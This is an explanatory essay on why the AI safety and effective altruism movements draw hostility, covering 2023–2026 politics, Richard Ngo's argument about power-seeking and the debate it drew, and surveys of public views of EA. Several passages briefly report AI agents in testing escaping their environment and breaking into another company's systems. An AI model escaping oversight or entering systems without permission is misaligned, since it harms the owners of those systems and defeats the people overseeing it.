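# Why the AI safety movement draws hostility, and the evidence for each proposed cause

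## What is the AI safety movement, and what hostility has it met?

The AI safety movement is a loose network of researchers, charities, funders and campaigners who work to prevent a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Their central fear is loss of control, in which companies build systems more capable than people, the systems pursue aims their makers did not intend, and nobody can stop them. The worst outcome they fear is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, a danger known as existential risk. Much of the technical work is on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want. Other members test models for dangerous abilities, draft policy, or campaign for laws and slower development.

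In his 2026 essay *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer traces concern about AI safety to warnings by the computing pioneer Alan Turing in the 1950s. Organised work on the problem grew out of two heavily overlapping communities half a century later.

### Roots, money and people

One of them is effective altruism (EA), a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find where money or work does the most good. It goes back to a 1972 argument by Singer, which The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, retells. Singer argued that since reasonable people agree they should ruin their clothes to save a drowning child, they should also give up larger comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good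 charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income.

Effective altruists became concerned about AI through longtermism, the view that protecting future generations is among the most pressing moral tasks. If a vast number of people could still be born, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction may outweigh a great deal of good done today. Those who accepted this reasoning looked for possible causes of human extinction and listed AI alongside nuclear war and bioterrorism.

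The other community is the rationalists, who gathered online around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Rationalists prize reasoning from evidence and probabilities. According to The New Republic, people often come to the community through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, which is more than 600,000 words long and has a hero who thinks like a rationalist.

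Effective altruism is much broader than AI safety, though its critics often treat the two as the same. Singer cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identified with EA, in which 61% would put the movement's resources into relieving present suffering, human and animal, and only 35% leaned towards long-term causes, which the survey then took to include AI safety. He adds that opinion has since moved a long way towards concern about AI, so the figures probably understate its present weight. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP that global health and development has for many years received much more money than AI (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

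Two technology entrepreneurs fund much of the work. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who gives through Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), and Jaan Tallinn, who helped to develop Skype. A third donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, was for a time the best known, until his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

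Money and people have also moved between the movement and the companies that build AI. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*), and Bankman-Fried was an early investor in Anthropic. Many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They did so because they believed AI could both greatly advance humanity and do great harm, according to Forlini (2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

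Anthropic has the closest ties of the three. Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, once shared a home with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Karnofsky is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, and now works there. Yet both Amodeis reject the label, and Daniela told *Wired* in 2025 that she does not identify with it.

The AI safety movement includes charities, funders, campaigners and independent researchers whose purpose is to prevent catastrophe, but not the companies that build and sell the most advanced models, even when their founders share the movement's fears and hire its members. Hardly any critics in 2026 made this distinction, and much of the hostility toward effective altruism that autumn began with statements by company executives.

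### Four groups of critics

A backlash against the AI safety movement is organised or widely voiced hostility to its donors, its members and their motives. Many people think the movement's forecasts are wrong, and many dislike AI, but neither attitude is a backlash. The hostility has come from people who agree on little else, so an explanation that fits one group of critics may not fit another.

The general public needs to be considered separately because its opinions differ so much from those of officials and investors. In a *Politico* poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity.

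Elected officials and governments are another group, which in 2026 mostly means the administration of President Donald Trump. Its members argue that the safety worldview would make the United States fall behind China, but they are less united than their posts suggest. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* describes Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, pressing for more oversight and meeting almost daily to discuss AI risks, while outside advisers urged the president to regulate lightly. In May, one of those advisers persuaded him in a last-minute call to drop an order for extended government review of AI models, but Wiles and Bessent later got a slimmed-down version signed.

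Those outside advisers belong mostly to the third group, technology investors and developers. This group includes venture capitalists, executives such as Jensen Huang, then the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and open-source developers, who publish models for anyone to use and alter. Some call themselves accelerationists and want AI built as fast as possible. Party affiliation is a poor predictor of hostility in this group. One Democratic donor with money in an AI company called effective altruists' beliefs "crazy" and dangerous in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

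The last group, AI ethics scholars, consists of researchers and advocates who focus on harms that AI does now, such as bias, surveillance and the abuse of workers. Many of them want stricter rules for AI companies, which puts them at odds with most of the investors, but they also distrust the safety movement.

A few people belong to two groups at once. David Sacks, the adviser who made that last-minute call, is a venture capitalist whose firm holds stakes in many AI start-ups. He was Trump's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026, then became co-chair of a White House technology council. When he attacks the movement, readers cannot tell from his words alone whether he is speaking as an official or as an investor.

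### From 2023 to the summer of 2026

AI ethics scholars were among the first to object publicly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Tallinn co-founded, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied within days that the letter focused on imagined future dangers and ignored the harm companies were already doing.

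That October, *Politico* reported that money from Open Philanthropy was paying for fellows in congressional offices. The same month, the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto that listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considers enemies of progress. In November, OpenAI's board, some of whose members had ties to effective altruism, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within a week, and several investors blamed the directors' philosophy for the affair. In 2024, investors and open-source developers fought SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, until the governor vetoed it in September.

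After Trump returned to office in 2025, the complaint about influence in Washington moved to conservative media. In September, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* carried an accusation against Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation. An unnamed former Defense Department official said Matheny had been deliberately placing people who shared his "AI-doomerism worldview" in government and among its contractors. The public part of the evidence was a 2017 talk in which Matheny told effective altruists that even fairly junior government posts can carry great influence. RAND replied that he values a wide range of views and wants to encourage young people to enter public service. The talk shows that he wanted effective altruists in government, but the article's only source for the claim that he placed them there is the anonymous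 official. Two months later, the Washington Examiner ran investigations of a charity linked to effective altruism that had fellows in government offices, and of a media fellowship funded by technology donors.

Even Humans First, a campaign to reach the president's own voters, drew suspicion. It attacks "Big Tech billionaires" for wanting to develop dangerous AI unchecked. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traced the campaign to a project of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy charity, and pointed to early money from Open Philanthropy.

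In February 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that fire without human involvement. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, threatened to cancel the company's $200 million contract, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Although the dispute was between a government and a supplier, some of Trump's supporters immediately blamed it on effective altruism. The partisan newsletter Dossier told its readers in *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* that effective altruists believe their moral reasoning entitles them to override constitutional processes. Hegseth himself has accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to try to force the military into submission.

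### The autumn of 2026

In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems. Public alarm was therefore already high when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and said in interviews that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew more than 100 million views. Bilal Chughtai then left Google DeepMind with a similar warning, and Josh Engels said he had moved from DeepMind to METR, a charity that tests AI systems.

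In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei described large benefits from AI as well as dangers, and asked companies to slow down so that their ability to align and monitor AI systems could keep up with the systems' capabilities. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly agreed. All of them run or chair AI companies, and none was speaking for the movement.

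Trump answered on Monday 14 September, writing on his social network that fear of AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax, comparable to the claims of Russian election interference and to his own impeachments. He added that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Hours later he called Huang, who was on stage with Sacks at a technology podcast's conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speaker, and Trump told the audience, "The robots will not be taking over."

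In the same few days, the hostility shifted from a prediction to a group of people. An official Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of Trump saluting, and promised that the country would go on dominating AI. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian", and the department circulated the clip under a heading about the dangerous ideology of effective altruism. Sacks argued that organisations with links to EA form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that lobbies for rules that would handicap the United States. The department later posted another picture of Trump and wrote in the caption that the new frontier of AI belongs to Americans, not to the doomers. By 17 September, Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI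 meme campaign*, was describing an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

Accounts of how the fight began differ slightly. The New Republic starts with the "Americanism" post, which it calls seemingly unprompted. Singer starts with the July break-in and Coxon's resignation, and thinks Michael was the first to publicly link Amodei's appeal to effective altruism. Singer's order fits the dates better, because the post came after a week of warnings from inside the companies and within a day or so of the president's own attack on them.

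Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir and an ally of Trump, made the longest argument in an essay published that week in The Free Press, an American online publication. Its editors presented the essay as a counterweight to warnings they had recently run. The Free Press Journal, an unrelated Indian newspaper, summarises it. Sankar argued that effective altruism is the ideological force behind the safety movement and that its adherents are trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. He cited as a precedent Bankman-Fried, who promised to use his fortune to protect humanity while he stole from his customers.

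Sankar made the political part of the charge more sharply in a post on X, which ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) reproduces in Spanish. He compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, arguing that a new vanguard claims special knowledge of humanity's probable future, much as the old revolutionary one claimed to know where history must go. In his account, both conclude that a small enlightened group has to restrict everyone else for their own good. Someone could accept every number in the safety researchers' forecasts and still find this objection persuasive, because it concerns who decides. But the argument relies on resemblance. Most people who ask for regulation of any industry claim to know something about its dangers, and asking a legislature for a law is different from seizing power.

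The week after, a memo began to circulate inside the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it for Axios, reported on 24 September that its author was a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. The memo is therefore not an official position, but it reached officials and was written for Trump. Singer gives a title that translates roughly as "Effective Altruism: Opposition Research File". The author accuses effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and claims that they built a pipeline of AI doom. A passage on "the Anthropic knot" describes the family and professional ties around the Amodeis. The memo also mentions Bankman-Fried, and it brings up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds without any direct link to Dario Amodei.

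Some later reports confuse who said what. Yáñez-Richards attributes the word "globalist" to the memo, but Axios attributes it to an unnamed source close to the administration, who was describing Amodei. Axios also gives a more personal explanation for the coldness towards him. Months earlier, officials had advised against a meeting with the president because, as one put it, "Dario's a little too weird".

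The language spread through the press over the following weeks. The New York Post wrote of a "wacky cult" and the conservative Daily Caller of an "AI Doomsday Cartel". On 12 October The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, also published a long attack on effective altruism, calling it a moral cover for the very rich, who can present the pursuit of wealth and power as a service to the future. Its writer acknowledged that this is untrue of many adherents and that some of them fund worthy projects. The memo and the essay show how little the critics share. Trump's adviser complained that effective altruists care too much about foreigners and animals, while the magazine's writer complained that their doctrine serves American billionaires.

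### The movement's answer, and what followed

Effective altruism has no leader who could reply for all of it, but Robinson came closest. In his AFP interview, published on 9 November, he conceded that "our ideas are just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that the movement could explain itself better. He treated the attention as a chance to open up, and pointed to attendance at an October conference in New York as a sign that the movement was recovering from the years after FTX. He also insisted that it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thought it was good on the whole that the movement has no spokesperson, even if its story sometimes goes untold.

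Singer was angrier, complaining in the Project Syndicate essay that the memo's author had dug up his most controversial ethical opinions, which were unrelated to effective altruism, without showing that they had influenced anybody in the movement. On 20 October, in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, Singer (2026) contrasted the movement's record with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. GiveWell estimates that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. Singer puts those donations at $1.4 billion in one essay and over $2.6 billion in the other, but gives the same number of lives in both. He also wrote that effective altruists had warned a decade ago that AI systems might not obey, and that the summer's break-ins by AI agents had confirmed the warning. He added that he is not an "AI doomer", and he has often criticised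 parts of the movement for paying too much attention to extinction.

Pointing to the malaria nets is a fair reply to anyone who calls effective altruism (EA) a sham. It does not answer Sankar's complaint about who gets to restrain a technology, and Singer says little about that. Robinson's distinction between EA and AI safety is accurate, but it does not defend the part of the movement under attack.

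No official inquiry into an organisation of the movement seems to have become public by December 2026. The closest is a reported Treasury review of the tax-exempt status of left-leaning charities. In a letter of 2 September on the Senate Finance Committee's website (2026), senators protested against the plan and listed the groups named by the New York Post: the Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations. None of these is an AI safety group, and the report predates the "Americanism" post by more than two weeks. The power to open congressional inquiries will soon pass to the Democrats, who won Congress on 3 November and take over its committees in January, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Probe Whether Nvidia's $26M in Contributions to Trump's Projects Influenced Approval*. Two senior Democrats had already begun to investigate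 the sale of Nvidia's chips to China. Huang, over whose phone Trump had addressed the conference in September, resigned from Nvidia on 12 November.

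## Does seeking influence provoke a backlash in itself?

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that people resist anyone who gathers power, whatever the stated reason, and that the AI safety movement gathers power more than most movements do. If he is right, the movement's ambitions would have made it enemies even without the FTX fraud.

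### Three claims about power

Ngo calls the movement "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power. He deliberately leaves motive out of the definition, and does not accuse members of selfishness or even of choosing the wrong strategy. But outsiders cannot check members' motives, because someone who wants money and government posts in order to prevent a catastrophe does much the same things as someone who just wants the money and posts.

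He gives six examples. Members of the movement try to raise a lot of money, gain influence in governments and companies, and control how AI systems get their values. They favour people who worry about AI risk when awarding jobs and grants. They try to withhold some information, including research and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also recruit students, some still at school. Charities commonly raise money and recruit people, but withholding a technology or choosing a machine's values is less ordinary because it affects people who never joined the movement.

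Ngo accepts that everyone has to seek some influence to get anything done, but he thinks the AI safety movement does so more than most advocacy groups, for three reasons. First, its members lean towards consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong only by their results, and a person who reasons backwards from a desired result soon notices that power would help. Second, they feel unusual urgency and responsibility, and many believe that the rest of the world will act too late and that somebody needs a central plan. Third, they focus on elites with similar motives, partly because the movement is younger than environmentalism, its risks are more abstract, and its founders set the pattern.

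Readers first questioned the comparison with other movements. One listed the Sierra Club, the Club of Rome, the Mont Pelerin Society, the Fabian Society and the Anti-Defamation League, and asked whether Ngo was sure that these seek less power. Ngo answered that he had written "most" groups, not "any", that movements differ in too many ways to compare directly, and that he would now add rapid growth to his reasons. The reader replied that environmentalists spent more than $30 million on lobbying in 2023 and have parties in 90 countries, while a very hostile *Politico* article had put AI safety lobbying at around $2 million. Someone else argued that the sums hardly matter, because AI lobbying will probably have larger and more lasting effects. That may be true, but it concerns how much is at stake in a field rather than how much power a movement is gathering. By the reader's figures, environmentalists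 were well ahead in lobbying money and political parties, so Ngo's claim holds only if he means power relative to a movement's size or age.

His next claim is that the world has strong defences against power-seeking. People look past the argument for a policy and ask who would end up stronger. Ngo considers this a sensible habit, since arguments are often excuses that people invent after deciding to pursue power. He lists five kinds of backlash that AI safety had already met:

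- public criticism of decisions not to release models
- public criticism of centralised funding, such as billionaire philanthropy
- journalism that treats AI safety as something like a conspiracy
- complaints from AI ethics scholars about "whose values" AI systems will follow
- an accelerationist movement that formed around open-source AI

He does not tell the movement to avoid all this no matter what, because he thinks people overestimate the damage bad publicity does, and that trying to avoid it often does more harm than the publicity would. But the damage accumulates, and it encourages a tribal mood in which both sides stop looking for the truth.

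One reader responded with a parody, an imaginary sequel claiming that society has defences against people who pursue legitimacy. It offers a matching list of evidence, such as critics attacking those who try to persuade the public and powerful actors refusing to join cooperative plans. The criticism is fair, because any conspicuous movement attracts critics. A list of their complaints cannot show that power provoked them unless someone also looks at groups that gained power and met no complaints.

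Ngo's last claim is that strategies that depend on gaining power will become riskier. People who took AI seriously early can invest money, time and contacts that will bring them far more power if AI becomes much more important. As others notice, he argues, the struggles over who controls AI will grow and draw in people who are extremely good at winning them. By the autumn of 2026 the president, the Defense Department and the head of Nvidia had all entered the dispute, much as he expected. This is weak support for his theory of backlash, because almost anyone who thought AI would become valuable would have predicted a bigger fight over it.

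He therefore recommends that the movement put more effort into legitimacy, by informing the public and by designing ways to keep anyone from holding too much power. He also thinks it should care less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent in a crisis, because events will make them worry anyway. In a later addition, he warned against believing that it is one's job to "ensure" a good outcome. He argued that people who believe this will try to control everyone who might spoil the plan, and that when the attempt backfires, they will grow more anxious and seek more control.

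Some sympathetic readers drew other lessons. Will Aldred suggested that the movement could get better at winning power struggles, which he admitted would be uncooperative. *Pragmatisation the way forward*, a reply to a different post by Ngo, argues similarly for working with money and power instead of trying to repair the field's norms. Lukas Gloor doubted that competence and concern about AI risk are so separate, arguing that someone who still dismisses the risk has probably missed something important. Ngo agreed in part, but said that people who take the risk seriously tend to lack other skills, because those who are good with very abstract ideas are seldom good at acting in fast-moving situations.

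Others found it odd that this advice came from an employee of OpenAI. They pointed out that the company was trying to build the most powerful technology in history and would probably benefit if the safety movement had less influence. The reader who pressed this point hardest still thought Ngo was sincere. Ngo added a disclosure and a note that AI companies seek power too, which he called a big reason why society distrusts them. He had focused on the movement because everyone already assumes that the companies seek power.

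That note leaves a gap in the theory. If people resisted power as such, their first target should be the AI companies, which have far more money and influence than the charities. But many of the technology investors who attack the movement own shares in those companies, so they can hardly object to power in general. More plausibly, they object to power that others might use to restrain them, which is close to what Ngo's most useful critic had in mind.

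### Harvard, Jane Street and the Gates Foundation

The critic, a commenter under the post, denied that the world resists power-seeking. They argued that people resist being disempowered and object when others break norms to gain power, and that there are many ways to become powerful without disempowering others or breaking norms.

Several well-known institutions between them do at least four of the six things on Ngo's list. The critic wrote that only one of them, the bank Goldman Sachs, has a bad reputation, and that it has one because people think it is greedy. The Gates Foundation has a lot of money and wants other billionaires' money too. It influences how technology develops, works with dozens of governments and sometimes lobbies them. Ordinary think tanks exist to influence governments. Harvard University, the trading firm Jane Street and Goldman Sachs recruit more elite students than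 all effective altruist groups put together, and control more money than Open Philanthropy did. Jane Street and Goldman Sachs also guard private information worth billions of dollars.

So why does AI safety meet so much more hostility? The critic proposed five causes:

- The movement bends norms, for instance when billionaires pay for rather nebulous causes, and people close to it have sometimes broken them, as in the financial and campaign-finance crimes at FTX.
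- It cannot give a credible assurance that it will not disempower others. AI has enormous military and economic uses that nobody yet knows how to govern, people fear that a consequentialist movement will take power by any means, and one of its oldest institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used to hope for a "pivotal act", a single drastic use of AI to stop all dangerous rivals.
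- AI companies have reason to engage in safetywashing, which means presenting their work as a contribution to safety when it does little for it. This makes people wary of anyone who talks about safety.
- AI ethics scholars and open-source developers had causes of their own before the movement became prominent. They think those causes matter more and that existential risk is stealing attention from them.
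- People in AI safety are bad at diplomacy and communication, so outsiders take them for allies of the AI companies or suspect some other hidden motive.

The critic gave one or two examples for some of these explanations and did not measure how much any of them matters. They are hypotheses, and they could explain hostility from different people. For example, a scholar of algorithmic bias may resent the movement as a rival cause, but a venture capitalist is unlikely to attack it for that reason.

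Ngo replied that Jane Street seeks power in the sense that it tries to make money, which is normal for a company. Thousands of firms are about as large, and it has no political programme or movement to mobilise. He added that many people do resent companies for having too much power, especially on the left and in Europe. He thought "greed" was too simple an explanation for hostility towards Goldman Sachs, because the bank's critics believe its greed leads it to capture politicians, evade regulators and deceive people. The Gates Foundation does fairly uncontroversial work and mostly stays out of wider politics, yet many people distrust and fear it, and Bill Gates has become a symbol of a hated global elite and the subject of numerous conspiracy theories. Ngo expected a more political foundation to fare worse.

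The Gates example is the strongest point in his reply, because it removes the critic's best case of a philanthropist who is both powerful and well liked. But it does not show why people dislike Gates, who was a very rich and famous businessman before he was a philanthropist. Neither side cited a survey of what people think of the foundation, Harvard or Jane Street, so both were relying on impressions of their reputations.

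Ngo then conceded that "gaining power triggers defences" was only a first approximation, and that a proper theory would have to cover what the defences are and what triggers them. He called the critic's list a good start and added three items: a broad political agenda that lacks near-universal support, opaque dealings with other powerful actors, and open-ended scope to expand. The AI safety movement has at least the last of these, since AI has uses everywhere and a group that worries about it can find a reason to take an interest in almost anything.

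After that concession, the two accounts differ only on whether a movement could gain power in a way that nobody minded. In another exchange under the post, a reader imagined Alice, who goes to a networking event hoping to get a job in housing policy, and thought it absurd to call her power-seeking. Ngo replied that one event is not a bid for power, just as one grain of sand is not a heap, but that if Alice pitches herself to every powerful person she can find, other people will notice and think less of her. The reader accepted that some ways of seeking power have social downsides. Ngo argued that every way of gaining power has a downside, and that the hope of avoiding it by being cleverer is mostly an illusion. He allowed that a skilful individual can often avoid it, but thought a movement would find this harder because it would have to recruit politically shrewd people, who would change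 its culture.

Ngo's best example fits the critic's account at least as well as his own. He believed that hostility to open-source AI within the safety movement did a lot to turn accelerationism from anonymous Twitter accounts into a political force. He mentioned flags daring the authorities to "come and take" people's computer chips, and several libertarians whom opposition to SB 1047 had pushed towards the accelerationists. When asked for more evidence, he said he couldn't think of any he could show and was relying on impressions from knowing people on both sides. Even if those impressions are right, the flags' owners were reacting to a threatened loss, which is what the critic meant by disempowerment. They might have reacted the same way to a bill from a group with little power or money, if it had a chance of passing.

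Environmentalism suggests the same thing. One reader explained the backlash against it without mentioning power, saying that environmentalists want polluters to pay for the damage they do, and polluters fight because nobody likes a new cost. Mike Levine applies similar reasoning to AI in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thinks commercial interests and a dislike of any responsibility had already made enemies for the movement, and its pursuit of influence merely "activated and organized" them. Another reader later reviewed *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* and gave it a score of zero, arguing that polarisation was inevitable once AI safety became a prominent political issue.

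### One power base or several?

All of this assumes that there is a single movement to be suspicious of, which two readers disputed. One said that people interested in AI safety are too varied to count as a community, citing the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Dawn Song and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and suggested that Ngo meant the alignment researchers of the San Francisco Bay Area. The other thought even that group was too broad, arguing that Lightcone, which runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, and MIRI have little to do with Open Philanthropy and the research groups around it, and that Open Philanthropy could not even give Lightcone money. A third reader explained that Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, which supplied Open Philanthropy's funds, had ruled out grants to organisations that build up the rationalist community.

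Ngo replied that a Muslim would not be impressed to hear from an Episcopalian neighbour that Episcopalians share no power base with Baptists because the two argue about theology and have different main donors. He argued that differences that seem large to insiders look small from outside, and that people usefully speak of "big tech" as one power although its companies compete fiercely. He proposed judging whether factions form one power base by how fiercely they fight each other and how many policies they jointly support. By those tests he thought AI safety was one power base, since most of its factions support laws on AI and efforts to warn policymakers, and none had treated another as harshly as accelerationists and safety advocates treat each other. He added that people who start to worry about AI often arrive at power-seeking strategies on their own, without any Bay Area connection, and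 that most proposals for regulation would have safety experts decide which models companies may release.

Lightcone's defender held firm, describing a career spent trying to build neutral institutions that inform people and help them decide well, and avoiding any plan in which "me and my friends get powerful and then solve our problems". The commenter argued that such plans conflict with other people's plans for power and waste most of their resources on the fight. Thousands of others in the field feel the same way, said the commenter, who also claimed to have argued for firing various people and to have tried to make the effective altruism community shut down or disappear. Another reader was then less inclined to group Lightcone with the rest. Ngo had already agreed that Lightcone was among the least power-seeking organisations in the movement, but would not say the same of MIRI, which by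 then was campaigning for policies that strongly concentrate power.

A reader who knew more about churches complicated the analogy by pointing out that conservative Anglicans and Baptists collect money from separate members and govern themselves very differently, yet campaign together against abortion. Similarly, several AI safety organisations in 2024 distrusted one another but often wanted the same laws. An opponent of those laws has no reason to care about the distrust. Lightcone's defender thought OpenAI, at least, was obviously a separate power. The reply was that someone who did not believe in the technology might not see even that. Safety-minded staff had done some of OpenAI's most important work, and its chief executive had been the best-known advocate of large-scale AI regulation.

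An organisation that holds back from seeking influence to avoid suspicion gains little if outsiders cannot tell it apart from others in the movement, because they will blame it for what the others do.

### A small secretive group and a large open one

Suppose a dozen people with a modest budget place their friends in government offices and hide who pays for it. Meanwhile, an organisation with a million members publishes its donors and its meetings with officials, and campaigns for a single law. If hostility follows the amount of power, as Ngo first proposed, the large organisation should meet much more of it. If the critic is right, the small group should provoke far more anger than its size would suggest once it is discovered, and the large organisation should meet little hostility unless its law takes something away from people. Ngo's amended version counts opaque dealings as a trigger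 and predicts some hostility towards both groups, which makes it more realistic but also harder to refute.

The events of 2023 to 2026 include rough equivalents. Open Philanthropy funded a few fellows in congressional offices. Their posts were legal, but critics repeatedly objected to who was paying for them. Jason Matheny of RAND was anonymously accused of deliberately placing like-minded people in government. Humans First did more or less what Ngo recommends by taking its case to ordinary voters, and the Washington Examiner criticized its origins and early funding. None of these complaints depended on size. Shyam Sankar's complaint about a new vanguard did not depend on secrecy either, and a full list of donors would not have reassured him. Opponents also fought SB 1047, even though it was a public bill whose full text they could read.

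These cases favour the critic, because people reacted more to concealed influence and the prospect of restrictions than to the movement's overall influence. But the sources are biased towards emphasising concealment. Journalists look for hidden things to uncover, so their stories about influence tend to stress secrecy, and an investor who fears a new law has good reason to talk about secret donors instead of his own losses.

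A better test would require choosing a set of movements and institutions before looking at how people treated them. Ngo started from instances of backlash and his critic from organisations that had largely escaped it, so each selected cases that favoured his own conclusion. A fairer sample might include the environmental groups that readers named, some large foundations, and some campaigns that few people remember. The researcher would record each group's money, lobbying and government posts year by year. Separately, they would record whether the group disclosed its donors, how wide its aims were, and what other people would have lost under its proposals. Hostility would need a separate measure for each audience, because a foundation can be popular with voters and hated by an industry. It would also need some adjustment for fame, because people don't attack groups they have never heard of.

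The most useful evidence would be the order of events. If power alone provokes people, hostility should rise as a group's budget and staff grow, even in years when it demands nothing new and no scandal breaks. If the critic is right, hostility should stay low in those years and start when a scandal is exposed or a bill is introduced. One of Ngo's readers asked for a more rigorous comparison with the climate movement, but nobody in the discussion supplied one.

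## Does the general public distrust the movement?

Most Americans worry about AI and have little trust in the companies that build it. Most have no opinion of effective altruism, because in 2025 only one or two adults in a hundred could explain what it was. Polls about AI or AI companies don't measure what people think of those who warn about AI, because somebody can dislike AI and distrust OpenAI without having heard of the safety movement.

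Pollsters hardly ever ask about the AI safety movement, though they often ask about AI and, somewhat less often, about AI companies. The few questions that come close are about effective altruism, which only partly overlaps with AI safety.

### How many people know what effective altruism is?

The best figures come from *Pulse*, a series of large surveys of American adults by Rethink Priorities. Rethink Priorities is a research organisation that advises charities and funders, and it posts its results on the Effective Altruism Forum, so it is close to the movement it asks about. For the first wave, in the summer of 2024, it recruited 4,890 respondents, using quotas for different kinds of people. It then used a statistical model to estimate how people of each age, sex, income, education, race, party and region would answer, and weighted the estimates to match the adult population. *Wave 2 of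 Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) covers the second wave, which surveyed about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025.

Respondents first saw a list of terms and ticked the ones they had heard of. About 12% ticked effective altruism, but 8% ticked "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented to see how many people would claim to know a phrase because its words sounded familiar. Fewer people ticked longtermism (5%) than the invented term.

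The researchers therefore asked people who had ticked effective altruism whether they understood it, and had those who said yes explain it in their own words. The stricter of two tests required an explanation to include a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or to mention a person or scandal associated with the movement. The looser test allowed vaguer answers, but text copied from the internet failed both. About 1% of adults or slightly fewer passed the strict test, and 1–2% passed the loose one.

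The movement's organisations and thinkers were just as obscure. About 6% of respondents claimed to have heard of GiveWell and 4% of Open Philanthropy, against 59% for the Gates Foundation and 63% for Doctors Without Borders. Respondents claimed to have heard of William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written extensively about existential risk, about as often as they did a made-up item. The figure for Sam Bankman-Fried was 20%.

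Among the people who passed either test, 65–70% felt at least slightly positive about effective altruism and 20–28% felt negative. Neither share had reliably changed since 2024. Jamie E and Moss think the FTX scandal may account for some of the negative views.

Of 1,000 typical adults, about 120 would say they had heard of effective altruism, but only 10 to 20 could say roughly what it is. If 20% to 28% of that smaller group are negative, then between two and six adults in 1,000 are both informed about effective altruism and hostile to it. By the same arithmetic, between seven and 14 are informed and favourable.

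These numbers are rough, since between 1% and 2% of 5,600 is only 56 to 112 people, and the estimate of hostility probably depends on about thirty respondents at most. The favourable share may also be too high, because some of the people who could explain effective altruism may have been members or friends of members. Knowledge of the idea was two to three times as common among men as among women, and it was highest between the ages of 25 and 45 and among the well educated. The movement's members have a similar profile. According to a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, they are mostly male and highly educated, with an average age of 32.

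### What people think when they read a description

The researchers showed everyone else a short description of effective altruists as people who "use reasoning and evidence to find the most effective ways of doing good". It gave the example of comparing charities by their results per dollar, and listed the main causes as global poverty, factory farming and risks to the long-term future, such as AI. Of those who read it, 57% reacted positively, 36% were neutral and 7% reacted negatively.

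This is a friendly description. It mentions AI only at the end, and it leaves out billionaire donors, staff in congressional offices and laws that would restrict what companies may build. Someone who likes the idea of comparing charities might still object to all of those. The answers show that few people dislike effective altruism's basic idea when a supporter explains it, but not that the public would trust the AI safety movement with influence over the government.

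Even so, Democrats were more positive (67% positive, 4% negative) than Republicans (50% positive, 10% negative). Both groups' positive shares had fallen since the first wave, when Rethink Priorities found 73% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans positive. Across the whole population, the decline was small and came mainly from people moving from positive to neutral. It was largest among Republicans, older people and those with less education.

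This decline is not good evidence that the backlash had begun. Only respondents who had not heard of effective altruism read the description, so they were very unlikely to be reacting to anything the movement had done. They may have become less favourable towards foreign aid, charity in general or experts who rank good causes, but the survey included no question about their reasons. The second wave also ended in April 2025, long before the administration began to attack effective altruism.

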